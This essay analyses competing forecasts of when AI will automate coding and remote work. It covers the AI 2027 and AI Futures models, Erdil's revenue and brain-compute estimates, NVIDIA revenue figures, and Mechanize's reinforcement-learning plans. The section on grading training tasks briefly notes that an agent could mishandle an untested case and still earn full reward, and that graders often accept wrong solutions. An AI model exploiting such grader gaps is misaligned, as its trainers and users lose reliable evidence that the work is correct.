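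The authors conceded a bug in how the model estimated how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. Lifland put the multiplier at 1.1 in early 2025 and at 8.5 for a superhuman coder. Halfway between the two, the code used their geometric mean, 3.06. He had meant to take the geometric mean of only the gains above 1, which are 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, for a multiplier of 1.87. When titotal ran the model backward, the bug produced multipliers below 1 for past years, as if early AI had slowed research down. Fixing it made the median date for a superhuman coder 9 months later.

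A graph on the *AI 2027* website was also wrong. Many readers took its curve for the model's output, but the authors had drawn it separately, and a mistake in the code made it bend differently than they had described. They apologized for the bug and said they should have labeled the curve more clearly. They added that the model's central path was lower in 2025, so plotting it instead would have made new AI systems look like stronger evidence for their forecast.

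They rejected titotal's conclusion that the model was bad and that people should not base decisions on work like it. Lifland argued that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to make some guess about AI, with or without putting a number on it, and that a flawed model together with judgment is better than judgment alone. That is reasonable, but the corrections were large. Together with others suggested by a second critic, Peter Johnson, they moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. That 27-month shift is longer than the 23 months between the publication of *AI 2027* and the superhuman coder in its story.

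### The model that replaced it

On 30 December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both supplements with a single model, the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. The model still estimates when this will happen by extending METR's trend, but it measures progress by effective compute (training compute multiplied by gains in software efficiency) instead of by the calendar, so the trend slows if investment or hiring does. In the second stage, AI improves from fully automated coding to research taste as good as the best human's. In the third, it improves itself without human researchers.

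Lifland told Filan that whether the third stage speeds up depends on two quantities, M and β. When software becomes 10 times as efficient, the AIs that a company trains with it have better taste, which raises the company's research effort by M factors of ten. Meanwhile ideas get harder to find, so the next tenfold gain requires the total of all research so far to grow by β factors of ten. If M is larger than β, each gain comes faster than the last. Lifland's team estimates M from surveys of researchers and from how quickly AI has moved through the human range at other skills. They estimate β from the history of software progress.

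With Lifland's median values, if only taste improves, each doubling of the speedup from AI takes 20% longer than the one before, whereas in the AI 2027 model each took about 30% less time. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. Growing compute and better coding also speed up progress in the new model, so a quick takeoff remains possible. The model gives a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of fully automated coding. Lifland raised that to 30% in his own forecast, partly because AI might also speed up chip design and production.

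With Lifland's median values, the new model also moves the arrival of a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years come from weaker speedups before coding is fully automated. Part of this came from fixing the bug that titotal found. The rest came from choosing a less optimistic path between today's AI and a superhuman coder, and from correcting a mistake about diminishing returns. The old model assumed that if AI doubles the speed of research, software keeps improving twice as fast indefinitely. Lifland now says this was wrong, because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner.

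The other three years come in roughly equal parts from slower expected growth in compute and staff, new estimates of values such as the pace of METR's trend, and treating experiment compute as an input to software progress. The old timelines model included only labor.

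## Why did Ege Erdil put full automation of remote work around 2045?

Kokotajlo and Lifland base their dates on AI research speeding itself up inside one company, which Erdil thought unlikely. In his April 2025 essay, he gave about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, progress in AI algorithms would run ten times as fast for at least a few months while the world's stock of chips no more than doubled. He admitted that his arguments against this were not very strong, and that if they were wrong, the chance would be about 50%. Assuming the acceleration can't happen if they are right, he gave his arguments about an 80% chance of being right.

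Without that acceleration, he needed a slower trend to extend, and there was no obvious candidate. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do. Extending the trend in the share of US income that goes to workers would put automation a century or more away. He argued that people who expect it within a few years are extrapolating from how impressive the models have become, and nobody knows how impressive a model has to be before it can do a job. He and Besiroglu instead used revenue, the computing power of human brains, and a count of the major abilities AI has gained so far.

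### Revenue as a measure of automation

Erdil asked how much AI would earn if it did all remote work, and how long the industry would take to earn that much. Wages make up about 60% of US output, and the economists Dingel and Neiman estimated that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. Together, these put remote work at about 28% of US output, or $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the same share worldwide would be about $30 trillion. In most countries, a smaller share of jobs can be done from home, so he lowered the figure to $20 trillion.

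He chose NVIDIA's revenue for the trend because the company, the leading seller of AI chips, publishes its accounts every quarter and sells to large technology companies as well as AI laboratories. NVIDIA (2025) reported $39.3 billion for the quarter to January 2025, or about $157 billion a year. That annual revenue would have to double seven times to reach $20 trillion.

Erdil calculated that if NVIDIA's annualized revenue kept growing exponentially, doubling about every 13 months, it would take 7 to 8 years to grow by the remaining $19.8 trillion. But since early 2023 it had been growing in a straight line, by about $20 billion every quarter. At that pace the same increase would take about 250 years, which he considered much too pessimistic. He preferred a path between the two, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% every time revenue doubles, compared with 50% in straight-line growth.

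If the growth rate falls by 30% after each doubling, each doubling takes 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as long as the one before. Starting from 13 months, the seven doublings take about 1.1, 1.5, 2.2, 3.1, 4.5, 6.4 and 9.1 years, or 28 years in total. The last doubling alone takes longer than the whole exponential path. If growth also slows during each doubling, the total is about 33 years. Erdil's median of 20 years is shorter than either total, presumably because he also gave weight to growth that does not slow. He based his 30% chance of full automation within ten years on the exponential path.

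Erdil wrote that the exact figure of 30% affects the date but not the conclusion that automation is decades away, because any slowdown would lead to it. But if growth fell by 10% per doubling, the seven doublings would take between 10 and 11 years, and at 20% they would take 16. Growth would have to fall by about 25% per doubling for them to take two decades.

His main evidence that growth can slow this much was the dotcom boom. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Since 2000 it has doubled at most twice more, after inflation. So a very fast-growing industry can slow down abruptly, but we can't infer from this one example how large the AI industry would be when it did the same.

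A more basic objection to the $20 trillion threshold is that it assumes customers would pay as much for AI's work as they now pay people. If competition among AI companies pushed the price down to a tenth of the wage, AI could do all remote work while earning $2 trillion. Even on the slowing path, NVIDIA would reach that in about seven years. Customers might also buy more work at the lower price, which would push revenue back up, but nobody knows by how much.

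NVIDIA's revenue also measures what companies spend on chips, not what AI earns. Companies buy chips in the hope of future sales, so chip revenue can run ahead of automation. It can also lag behind, because an AI company's revenue has to cover electricity, staff and any profit as well as chips. Many of the chips have nothing to do with remote work. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five AI developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of the rest ran recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see on social media.

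### NVIDIA's revenue since Erdil's forecast

Seven more quarters of results are now available. NVIDIA reported $68.1 billion for the quarter to January 2026, $96.2 billion for the quarter to July (NVIDIA, 2026), and $115.8 billion for the quarter to October. It expects about $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter to January 2027, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). The table compares these figures with the three paths, all starting from January 2025, in billions of dollars per quarter.

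| Quarter ending | Linear path | Slowing path | Exponential path | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 59 | 75 | 75 | 68 |
| July 2026 | 69 | 95 | 104 | 96 |
| October 2026 | 74 | 107 | 122 | 116 |
| January 2027 | 79 | 120 | 143 | about 130 (expected) |

The linear path has failed, since revenue in the latest quarter was more than 50% above it. Revenue is between the other two paths, which are still too close together for its level to show which is right. Its growth rate is more informative. NVIDIA's revenue completed its first doubling in spring 2026, and on the slowing path it would then grow by about 57% a year, but it grew by 103% in the year to October 2026. NVIDIA (2025) reported growth of 62% for the year before, so growth has sped up since Erdil wrote.

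The date depends heavily on when the slowdown starts. NVIDIA's latest quarterly revenue is equivalent to about $463 billion a year, which is 5.4 doublings short of $20 trillion. At the past year's pace, revenue would reach $20 trillion in early 2032. If the 30% slowdown started now, revenue would get there in about 2040. If the same slowdown had started in January 2025, revenue would have got there in late 2052, so 21 months without the slowdown have brought the date forward by about 12 years.

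NVIDIA is planning for more growth. Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). But there is good reason to expect a slowdown well before $20 trillion, nearly a fifth of current world output. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centers will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. This spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies doing the building. If the leading laboratories came to use most of the world's AI chips and still wanted four times as much compute each year, it would have to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

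Erdil made much the same argument. He expected AI to escape the fate of the dotcom boom eventually, because automating work across the whole economy also increases the output available for building more chips. But he thought this would happen only after AI had automated much of the economy, which is too late to bring full automation of remote work much closer. The newest figures show that he expected the slowdown too early, but they are much weaker evidence about whether NVIDIA can grow another fortyfold without one.

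### Enough computing power to match every brain

Erdil's next calculation was based on inference compute. He argued that AI's advantage over people is greatest on tasks that brains did not evolve to do, such as arithmetic, and shrinks as AI takes on more ordinary tasks. He therefore expected the first AIs able to do all remote work to need at least as much compute as the brains of the people now doing it. His default date for AI overtaking human work was the point when the world's AI inference uses more compute than all human brains.

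Erdil calculated that in 20 years a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ operations if chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10³³ operations a year, or about 10²⁶ FLOP per second. He put a human brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so 8 billion brains come to about 10²⁵, a tenth of what that spending would buy.

By his figures, all of NVIDIA's data center chips together could do about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second at the end of 2024. Reaching 10²⁶ would take a 25,000-fold increase, or 66% growth a year for 20 years. Roughly a hundredfold would come from higher spending, up from about $100 billion in 2024, and the remaining 250-fold from cheaper computing. The 250-fold gain is reasonable because it requires chips to become about 32% more cost-effective each year, close to the historical rate of about 30% reported by Epoch AI.

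The figure of $10 trillion a year is harder to justify. It is also roughly what NVIDIA would be earning after 19 years on the slowing path, so the brain calculation partly repeats the revenue calculation. Their agreement on roughly 20 years is therefore weaker support for the date than it seems.

The comparison with brains works only if AI gets about as much useful work out of each operation as a brain does. At 66% growth a year, the date would be about four and a half years earlier if AI were ten times as efficient. A tenfold error in the estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for one brain would move the date by the same amount, earlier or later.

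Erdil's argument was about people who do remote work, but his calculation included the brains of everyone alive. If one person in ten could do their job remotely, those workers' brains would come to about 8 × 10²³ FLOP per second, which AI chips would reach around 2035 on Erdil's own growth path. Chips can also run day and night, while a full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. But AI companies need a large part of their compute for research and training, and chips rarely reach their advertised speed.

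Besiroglu made a similar comparison for learning. He told Patel that a human brain uses perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP to train itself, which is about 30 years at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and that AI training runs had recently passed this. GPT-4 used roughly twenty times as much and could not hold a remote job, so matching the brain's training compute was not enough for AI to learn what a person learns. This fits Erdil's view that AI will need at least as much compute as people do, but it also suggests that matching the brain's compute may not be a significant threshold.

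The stock of chips has grown quickly since 2024. Epoch AI counts it in H100-equivalents, named after the NVIDIA chip most widely used for AI in 2023 and 2024. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which matches Erdil's estimate for one brain. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives an uncertainty of about a factor of two for most of its estimates for individual chips.

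Twenty million brains is one for every 400 people alive. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 and expects similar growth in 2026. If it kept tripling, it would match all human brains in mid-2031. If it grew 66% a year, as Erdil's calculation implies, it would do so in late 2037. His later date includes a tenfold margin over all human brains, which he chose because $10 trillion a year is an enormous investment and AI might be less efficient than people.

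Like the revenue calculation, this one is a better guide to when AI will be widely used for remote work than to when it will be able to do that work, because a company could build an AI able to do any remote job while it had chips to run only a few thousand copies.

### What a chip earns

A company can copy AI workers freely and use its compute to replace the most productive human workers first. Erdil accepted that these advantages would matter in the long run, but he saw no sign of them in the revenue of 2025. The world had a few million H100-equivalents and the AI industry earned a few tens of billions of dollars a year, so each H100-equivalent brought in about $10,000 a year, roughly the same as world output per person. Revenue per H100-equivalent had not grown since ChatGPT came out, although the models had improved enormously. He expected no dramatic increase before AI automated the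 economy, and said a fall by the end of the decade would not surprise him.

Anthropic's figures now point the other way, with revenue per chip roughly doubling or tripling in the first seven months of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the company had at least 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when its annualized revenue was about $9 billion, or at most $9,000 for each. By the end of July 2026, annualized revenue had reached about $65 billion, according to the Reuters report. Epoch AI expects Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute to grow about fourfold over 2026. If Anthropic's grew at a steady pace, it had about 2.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of July, and its annualized revenue was nearly $30,000 for each. Even if it already had the 4 million expected by December, the figure was about $16,000.

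It is less clear whether AI compute worldwide brings in $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent. The running stock had probably grown to between 23 and 30 million H100-equivalents by the end of July, so the AI industry would have to earn $230 to $300 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned a little over $100 billion. Other companies earn money from AI too, but it is hard to tell how much of an advertising company's revenue comes from its chips. A single AI developer is a fairer test of whether better models earn more from the same compute, though Anthropic is an unusually successful one.

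Rental prices also suggest that Erdil was wrong about this. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that the hourly rental price of an AI chip had risen about 30% that year, although chips normally lose value as better ones come out. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* argues that smarter models make the same compute worth more. An H100 that could do a software engineer's job would be worth over $250,000 a year at the engineer's salary, 15 times its current rental price. An AI as efficient as a brain could do the job on one H100, by Erdil's own estimate of how much a brain computes. However, millions of these AI engineers would push down the price of engineering work, and part of the recent rise in rents comes from a shortage of chips.

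How much this changes the forecast depends on how far revenue per chip can rise. At $10,000 per H100-equivalent, the AI industry would need 2 billion of them to earn $20 trillion, a hundred times what it had bought by the end of 2025. At $30,000 it would need a third as many, which brings the date only about two years closer if compute grows 66% a year. At $250,000 it would need 80 million, four times the 2025 stock. Erdil's long forecast is consistent with Anthropic's figures, but it would not hold if an AI could earn an engineer's salary on one chip in many different jobs.

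### Counting the abilities still missing

Besiroglu gave Patel a different way to estimate the date. Over roughly the previous ten years, the compute used for the largest training runs had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and AI had gained perhaps three major abilities. It learned to play complex games such as Go between about 2015 and 2020, then to use language well, and then to reason abstractly, including in coding and mathematics. That is about one new ability every three years, or one for every three orders of magnitude of compute.

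He then asked how many more abilities AI would need to match people at remote work. He suggested staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and understanding images, sound and text together as people do. If all three are missing and each takes three years, they would arrive by about 2034. But if each takes three orders of magnitude more compute, AI needs nine more orders of magnitude, and Besiroglu thought only three or four were left before training and the factories behind it took up a substantial share of world output. That is enough for one more ability. The other two would have to wait for cheaper chips or a much larger economy.

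This limit still looks about right. Training compute for the largest language models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would use up three or four orders of magnitude by about 2030 or 2031. Epoch AI also worries that the supply of chips could limit growth at around the same time. If Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples, they will be using about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop there, since companies could still buy better chips and improve their methods.

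The count is much less certain. Besiroglu chose the three past abilities in hindsight, and someone else could reasonably list two or six. Compute also grew by about one order of magnitude a year throughout the period, so we can't tell from the record whether new abilities depend on compute, time or the number of researchers. These possibilities lead to similar dates while compute grows quickly, but very different ones after it slows.

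Patel objected that recent abilities had needed little extra compute. Turning a language model into a chatbot took about 1% more, and reasoning seemed to have needed little more, so learning to act independently on a computer might not need much either. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looked easy only to someone in 2025. Someone who wanted to build a reasoning model in 2015 would first have needed tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of text and much faster ways of running large models. He expected independent action to look simple in hindsight too, after years of work on everything it depended on. Erdil added that AlphaZero, which taught itself Go and chess, had also once looked like a foundation for general intelligence, but had not worked well when researchers tried to apply it to mathematics.

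Besiroglu's reply is a good reason not to treat 1% as the compute needed for a new ability, but it leaves open whether the part that takes the most compute is already done. If today's models can serve as the base for the three missing abilities, companies will not need three more orders of magnitude of compute for each one.

Patel asked what would change their minds. Besiroglu said he would change his view substantially if a model could download an arbitrary new game, one with no guides to it in the training data, and play it to the end. He would also change it considerably if OpenAI earned $500 billion a year. He thought $100 billion a year was fairly likely and would not read much into it. By August 2026, OpenAI was earning less than $50 billion a year.

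## Can more training turn today's models into agents able to hold a remote job?

Besiroglu's list of what AI still lacked included the ability to act independently, which AI researchers call agency. An agent pursues a goal through many steps without supervision, notices when a step has gone wrong and changes its plan. In spring 2025 neither side claimed that the best models did this well enough to hold a remote job, but they disagreed about how much the models still lacked.

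Patel put to Erdil and Besiroglu the optimistic view that the models are already small general intelligences, held back by how companies train and use them. On this view, they have had little practice with Slack or Gmail, and they get only a few minutes' worth of background about each job. Removing such restrictions, which Patel called "unhobbling", a term from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, should be much easier than inventing new abilities. Erdil and Besiroglu thought that agency did require new abilities, and new ways of training to produce them.

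### Jobs and the tasks inside them

Patel asked how much Erdil would change his mind if AI could book a flight by the end of 2026. Erdil expected AI to do this by the end of 2025 and did not think it would mean much. He said that even travel agents spend only a small part of their time booking things, so automating the booking would not automate the job. Patel replied that the rest of what people do on a computer is made up of tasks like booking a flight. Erdil compared this to saying that everything people do is just moving parts of their bodies. Each movement is simple, he said, but putting them together is hard.

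Suppose a job takes 500 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If it never notices its mistakes, it will finish the job without an error in fewer than 1% of attempts. If it catches and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, it will succeed about 60% of the time. So an agent can be good at every step and still be useless at the job, as Erdil supposed. But getting better at one skill, catching its own mistakes, could also make it useful quite suddenly, which is closer to what Patel had in mind.

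Their example of the missing skill was an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude played the video game *Pokémon Red*. Nobody had trained the model to play the game, but it had read a great deal about it. Erdil pointed out that Claude could probably give a stuck player decent advice on getting through Mount Moon, a cave in the game, but got stuck there itself for 48 hours. Patel said that Claude only had to connect its knowledge to its actions, and Erdil asked whether that was easy.

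### Moravec's paradox

Erdil thought that it was not easy mainly because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but matched people at outlining the cats in a photograph only in the 2010s.

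Moravec argued that evolution has had far longer to improve old skills, such as seeing and walking, than new ones, such as algebra. Erdil thought this explanation was incomplete. Basic communication is also old, yet computers are much better at it than people, measured by how much information they can exchange. He added a second condition, that doing the task better must have been very valuable for survival and reproduction. Communicating well brings little advantage when the rest of the species does it badly.

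He also asked what evolution could have improved. A brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes, 250,000 times less, so evolution can't have written people's skills into their genes. It could shape only the brain's layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and each person has to learn the rest. A person does this with no more compute than the largest AI models get, and with much less data. Since the models still do worse at many things, the brain must have better learning methods for those things. AI should catch up soonest where evolution did little to improve those methods, or where companies can make up the difference with more data.

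Erdil suggested that people find this surprising because they judge a task's difficulty by how much people's ability to do it varies. Crossing a cluttered room seems easy because nearly everyone can do it, while chess seems hard because few people play it well.

The paradox alone does not make remote work hard to automate, because it was originally about perception and movement, which remote jobs mostly don't require. In the same essay, Erdil listed software engineering, the abstract reasoning in AI research and much of senior management among the work that AI would partly or fully automate early, and expected it to automate the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later. The paradox supports a late date for remote work only if agency is one of the evolutionarily old skills.

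Patel thought long-term planning was a new ability in evolution. He said a lion can stalk a gazelle because evolution prepared it to, but only people can arrive in a desert or a tundra and work out a plan for living there. If he is right, AI should learn to plan about as easily as it learned to reason. Erdil replied that the genome has little room for instructions about gazelles, so animals too must learn to pursue long-term goals. He thought people pulled ahead because language and culture gave them much better material to learn from, and that an AI with the abilities animals already have might be enough for AGI. His view fits the models of 2025 rather well, because they had absorbed an enormous amount of culture but were clumsy at acting on it. Neither man offered a measurement, though. Erdil's rule of thumb, that AI will probably automate a skill earlier if people differ greatly in it,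 doesn't settle the question either. A remote job requires both running large projects and noticing when you have been walking in circles. People differ greatly in the first skill, which suggests early automation, and very little in the second, which suggests late automation.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he argues that nobody has ever tested it, that it reflects what AI researchers find worth working on, and that it cannot predict which problems will turn out to be easy. For instance, researchers have little reason to discuss tasks that both people and machines find easy, and leaving those tasks out could alone create the pattern. Narayanan also disagrees with the AI 2027 authors, since he considers superhuman AI reasoning a myth. Erdil called his own picture speculative and recommended it as one signal among many.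 It deserves about that much weight, and probably less on the question of agency, where it can support either answer.

Erdil also used the paradox to argue that AI will get slower and more expensive as it takes on agentic work. In his April 2025 essay, he estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of work done by Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports. Reasoning models and agents generate a lot of text for every answer or action, which makes them slower and more expensive to run. However, Erdil was comparing skills that computers have had for decades with one that was a few months old. The cost of a given ability also falls quickly. Besiroglu estimated that GPT-4o was perhaps a hundred times cheaper to run than the original GPT-4,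 released 14 months earlier. If agents start out slow and expensive, that would delay the use of AI for remote work more than it would delay AI's ability to do the work.

### AlphaZero and the case for speed

The two sides cite precedents that support opposite answers. Erdil and Besiroglu cite AlphaZero, the Go and chess program. Besiroglu said that a few years earlier, someone could have called it a "mini AGI" and proposed to unhobble it by adding text and context. He said this would not have worked because new abilities require rethinking how to train the models.

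The comparison rightly warns that an impressive system can be far from complete. But AlphaZero had practiced only board games, while a language model can do some useful work in most office jobs after a single training run. Patel similarly said that nobody in 2015 had a base on which to build reasoning, whereas the builders of agents now have one. AlphaZero may also have been narrow because its practice was narrow, in which case the remedy would be more varied practice.

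Patel cited reasoning, which had needed little extra training, as a precedent for agency. Erdil answered that this was foreseeable, because many of AI's landmarks since 1950, including chess and Go, had been feats of complex reasoning. Patel objected that AI had also won at *StarCraft*, a strategy game that requires planning over a fairly long time. Erdil considered the game too narrow to count. If he is right that reasoning was always going to be the easy part, the small amount of training it needed is weak evidence of how much agency will need.

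As evidence for fast progress, Patel also cited METR's time horizons, which were then doubling about every seven months. At that pace, a horizon of about an hour in spring 2025 would grow to roughly 250 hours, or six working weeks, by the end of 2029. Progress since then has been faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), written by a METR employee, reports that the model with the longest horizon in January 2026 could do five-hour software tasks about half the time. It also found that forecasts published on 14 January were already much too conservative a month later.

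Erdil questioned what the trend measures more than the trend itself. METR's tasks have to be compact and easy to score clearly, and he said AI researchers rarely work on problems like that. A person who did well on such tasks would probably be a good researcher, because abilities tend to be correlated in people, but they are less correlated in AI. Besiroglu noted in April 2025 that the model that seemed best at competitive programming was not the most helpful with actual code.

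The AI 2027 authors can grant much of this, since their forecast starts with one occupation. If an AI company can train models directly on the skills of AI research, it does not need an agent that can also run a travel agency. According to Patel, Scott Alexander argued similarly that models know a great deal but rarely connect ideas from different fields because nobody had trained them to, and that an RL environment rewarding such connections would take little extra compute. The argument assumes that somebody can build such an environment and grade what models do in it.

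### Mechanize's answer: more and better practice

The Mechanize founders agree with the optimists that the present approach can produce agents, and with the sceptics that it has not yet come close. They attribute the shortfall to a lack of practice. Today's reinforcement learning makes models good at the narrow tasks they trained on and much worse at anything else. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) call this "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem" in *How to fully automate software engineering*. They accept that AI learns much less efficiently than the brain, but they expect massive compute and data to make up for it. They write that nobody could have trained GPT-4 on the text available in 1980, even with enough compute, and they think the materials for training an AI software engineer were about as inadequate in 2025.

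Mechanize's founders plan to first train a model on records of professionals doing the job. Without this step, the model would fail every task and get no reward to learn from. They would then use compute to improve its performance through reinforcement learning in simulated workplaces. If these workplaces are varied enough, the founders expect models to become able to learn on the job from their own successes and failures, as people do. The simulated workplaces of 2025 were too crude for this. Agents often had no internet access, the tool that connected them to Slack could not search messages, and most of the simulations did not let several agents work together.

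The founders base their account of how this might happen on GPT-3. Before it, developers trained a language model on general text and then trained it again for each task. GPT-3 had seen so much text that it could pick up many tasks from a few examples. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect models to gain a similar ability when companies train them on thousands of different environments at once.

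Mechanize's founders estimate how much practice that would take from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Its reinforcement learning used about 600,000 math problems and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. At five minutes per problem, a person would need 50,000 hours, or about six years without a break. Companies were using around a thousand times as much compute for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from text. Using that much for reinforcement learning, with the same number of attempts at each problem, would take about 6,000 years of tasks, which the founders round to 10,000. They compare this to the work that went into Windows Server 2008 or the video game *GTA V*. The comparison understates the training, because their years include nights and weekends. Those 6,000 years equal about 26,000 working years of 2,000 hours each.

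In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason to doubt the analogy. In pre-training, a model learns something from every token, which is a word or piece of a word. In reinforcement learning, it may produce thousands or millions of tokens before it is graded, and a pass or fail grade carries at most one bit of information. Reinforcement learning with as much compute as GPT-3's pre-training therefore teaches a model less, and the gap widens as tasks get longer. This is a serious problem for month-long tasks but not a fatal one, because the model already has most of the knowledge it needs and a grader can score the parts of a long task separately.

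The training algorithm can also matter a good deal, even when the data stay the same. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* trained a small model to fix bugs. Two public training procedures got it to about 70% success on 160 practice tasks, and then it lost much of what it had learned. With an existing set of tasks left unchanged, a better procedure raised its score on a standard test from 47.4% to 62.0%. Cleaning up the tasks as well brought it to 65.0%. But the model practiced and was tested on bug fixes, which leaves open whether practice at many kinds of work would produce general agency.

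### Which work can a computer grade?

The founders need many training tasks, but grading every task automatically is a harder problem. To get enough tasks, they propose replication training, in which an AI has to reproduce an existing piece of software. For example, an agent might get a detailed specification of a program that encrypts and decrypts files and have to write a copy. The grader takes seconds to run the original and the copy on the same thousand inputs, including an empty file and a wrong password, and gives a reward only if every output matches. An agent that stops when its program looks good enough gets nothing, so the training rewards careful reading, persistence and going back to fix earlier mistakes. But if nobody thought to include the wrong password, an agent could mishandle it and still get the full reward. Snowflake found that nearly a third of the training tasks it audited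 accepted a wrong solution.

Suppose a customer asks the agent for "a page that shows which orders are late". The customer has not said whether "late" means after the promised date or after the date the buyer needed the order. A good engineer would ask, learn that warehouse staff will read the page on their phones, and write code that a colleague can change next year. A fixed set of tests would check one reading of the request, so it might fail an agent that asked a sensible question and got a different answer. An expert could judge the result instead, but training involves many attempts at the same task. Grading 64 attempts, at half an hour each and $100 an hour, would cost $3,200 each time the agent trained on the task. The expert also would not know whether the code is easy to change until somebody tried to change it.

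Production engineering, the work of keeping live services running, has the same difficulty. *A World Model for Operations* (Beckett, 2026) says that engineers usually find out from later incidents whether a decision was right, so there is no easily obtained reward to train on.

Companies have a financial reason to use longer and better tasks. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assume 64 attempts at each task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens. That is $480 of compute, or $2,400 if a company uses the task in five training runs. Spending $100 on building the task would waste most of that compute, so they predicted in August 2025 that AI companies would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. At $2,400 each, filling 10,000 years with 40-hour tasks would take about 2.2 million tasks and cost about $5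 billion, which large AI companies could consider spending. Filling them with five-minute problems at the same price would cost $2.5 trillion. The plan therefore seems to depend on long tasks, which are the hardest to grade unless the goal is as exact as copying a program.

PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for 'Automation of All Work'* reported that Mechanize promised at its launch to simulate work that includes long tasks without "clear criteria for success", coordinating with others and changing priorities. Two months later, the founders proposed replication training, which does have very clear criteria. They doubted it would be enough, writing that it might produce AI that completes very complex software from a precise design, but probably not AI that manages people or plans well outside software. They hoped it would lead to the next method, as pre-training had led to this one.

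The first half of that expectation has held up well. Redwood Research found in early 2026 that AI agents were especially good at replicating software. It explains that companies can train on checkable tasks, and that the agent can also test and fix its own work while doing them. Redwood Research thinks performance drops sharply on tasks that a trainer can check but the agent can't, and that the further drop on tasks that are hard for anyone to check is much smaller. This is a problem for Mechanize's approach to messy work. A clever grader would let companies train agents on vague customer requests, but an agent on a real job would still have no reliable way to know whether it had understood the customer. It would have to develop that judgment in training, and Redwood Research finds that judgment does not yet transfer well between fields. A commenter on its post added that AI does well at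 very long tasks partly because those tasks are easy to split among many helpers who know little about the whole, which would not be true of most jobs.

### Among the first jobs to go, and among the last

The founders expect AI to write nearly all code soon, but they don't expect engineers to disappear. Compilers, which translate programs into instructions for the machine, already write almost all machine code, and the number of software engineers has grown anyway. Erdil and colleagues expect engineers to spend more of their time deciding what to build, planning, testing and coordinating with other teams. They count the profession as fully automated only when technology companies need nobody with engineering expertise, which would take a drop-in remote worker. By then AI might have taken over much other office work, so software engineering could be one of the last white-collar jobs to be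 fully automated, even if coding is one of the first white-collar tasks to be automated.

The superhuman coder in *AI 2027* only has to code, so it could arrive early without contradicting the founders' account. The two accounts conflict over what happens next. In the scenario, the skills that engineers still have after March 2027 stay useful for a few months. Mechanize's founders expect those skills to be among the most durable in the economy, because nobody knows how to grade them.

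### Has Mechanize shortened its own forecast?

There is little sign that Mechanize's founders brought their forecasts forward in the company's first months. *AI startup Mechanize aims to replace all professional roles*, a summary of their June 2025 interview with the New York Times, puts the automation of all labor, including physical work, 10 to 30 years away. That is roughly the range Barnett and Erdil had given in the spring. The company's essays from that summer forecast training methods and prices, but give no year for remote work. Besiroglu had been moving his dates later. Most researchers brought theirs forward between 2023 and 2025, and FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) names him as an exception.

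Starting the company gave the founders no particular reason to change their dates. Erdil already counted real-world data among the bottlenecks in April 2025, and a 20-year forecast can allow for somebody working on that problem. But the argument in the GPT-3 essay is in tension with the one Besiroglu gave Patel two months earlier. Besiroglu estimated that each missing ability might need a thousandfold increase in training compute, and that the world could manage only about one more such increase. The GPT-3 essay also calls for a thousandfold increase, but only in reinforcement learning, which started so small that the increase would roughly double the cost of a training run. If that is enough to produce agency, one ability on Besiroglu's list needs much less compute than he suggested, and his date should be earlier. If it isn't enough, Mechanize's product will bring the automation of coding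 closer but leave the date for the last remote job about where Erdil put it.

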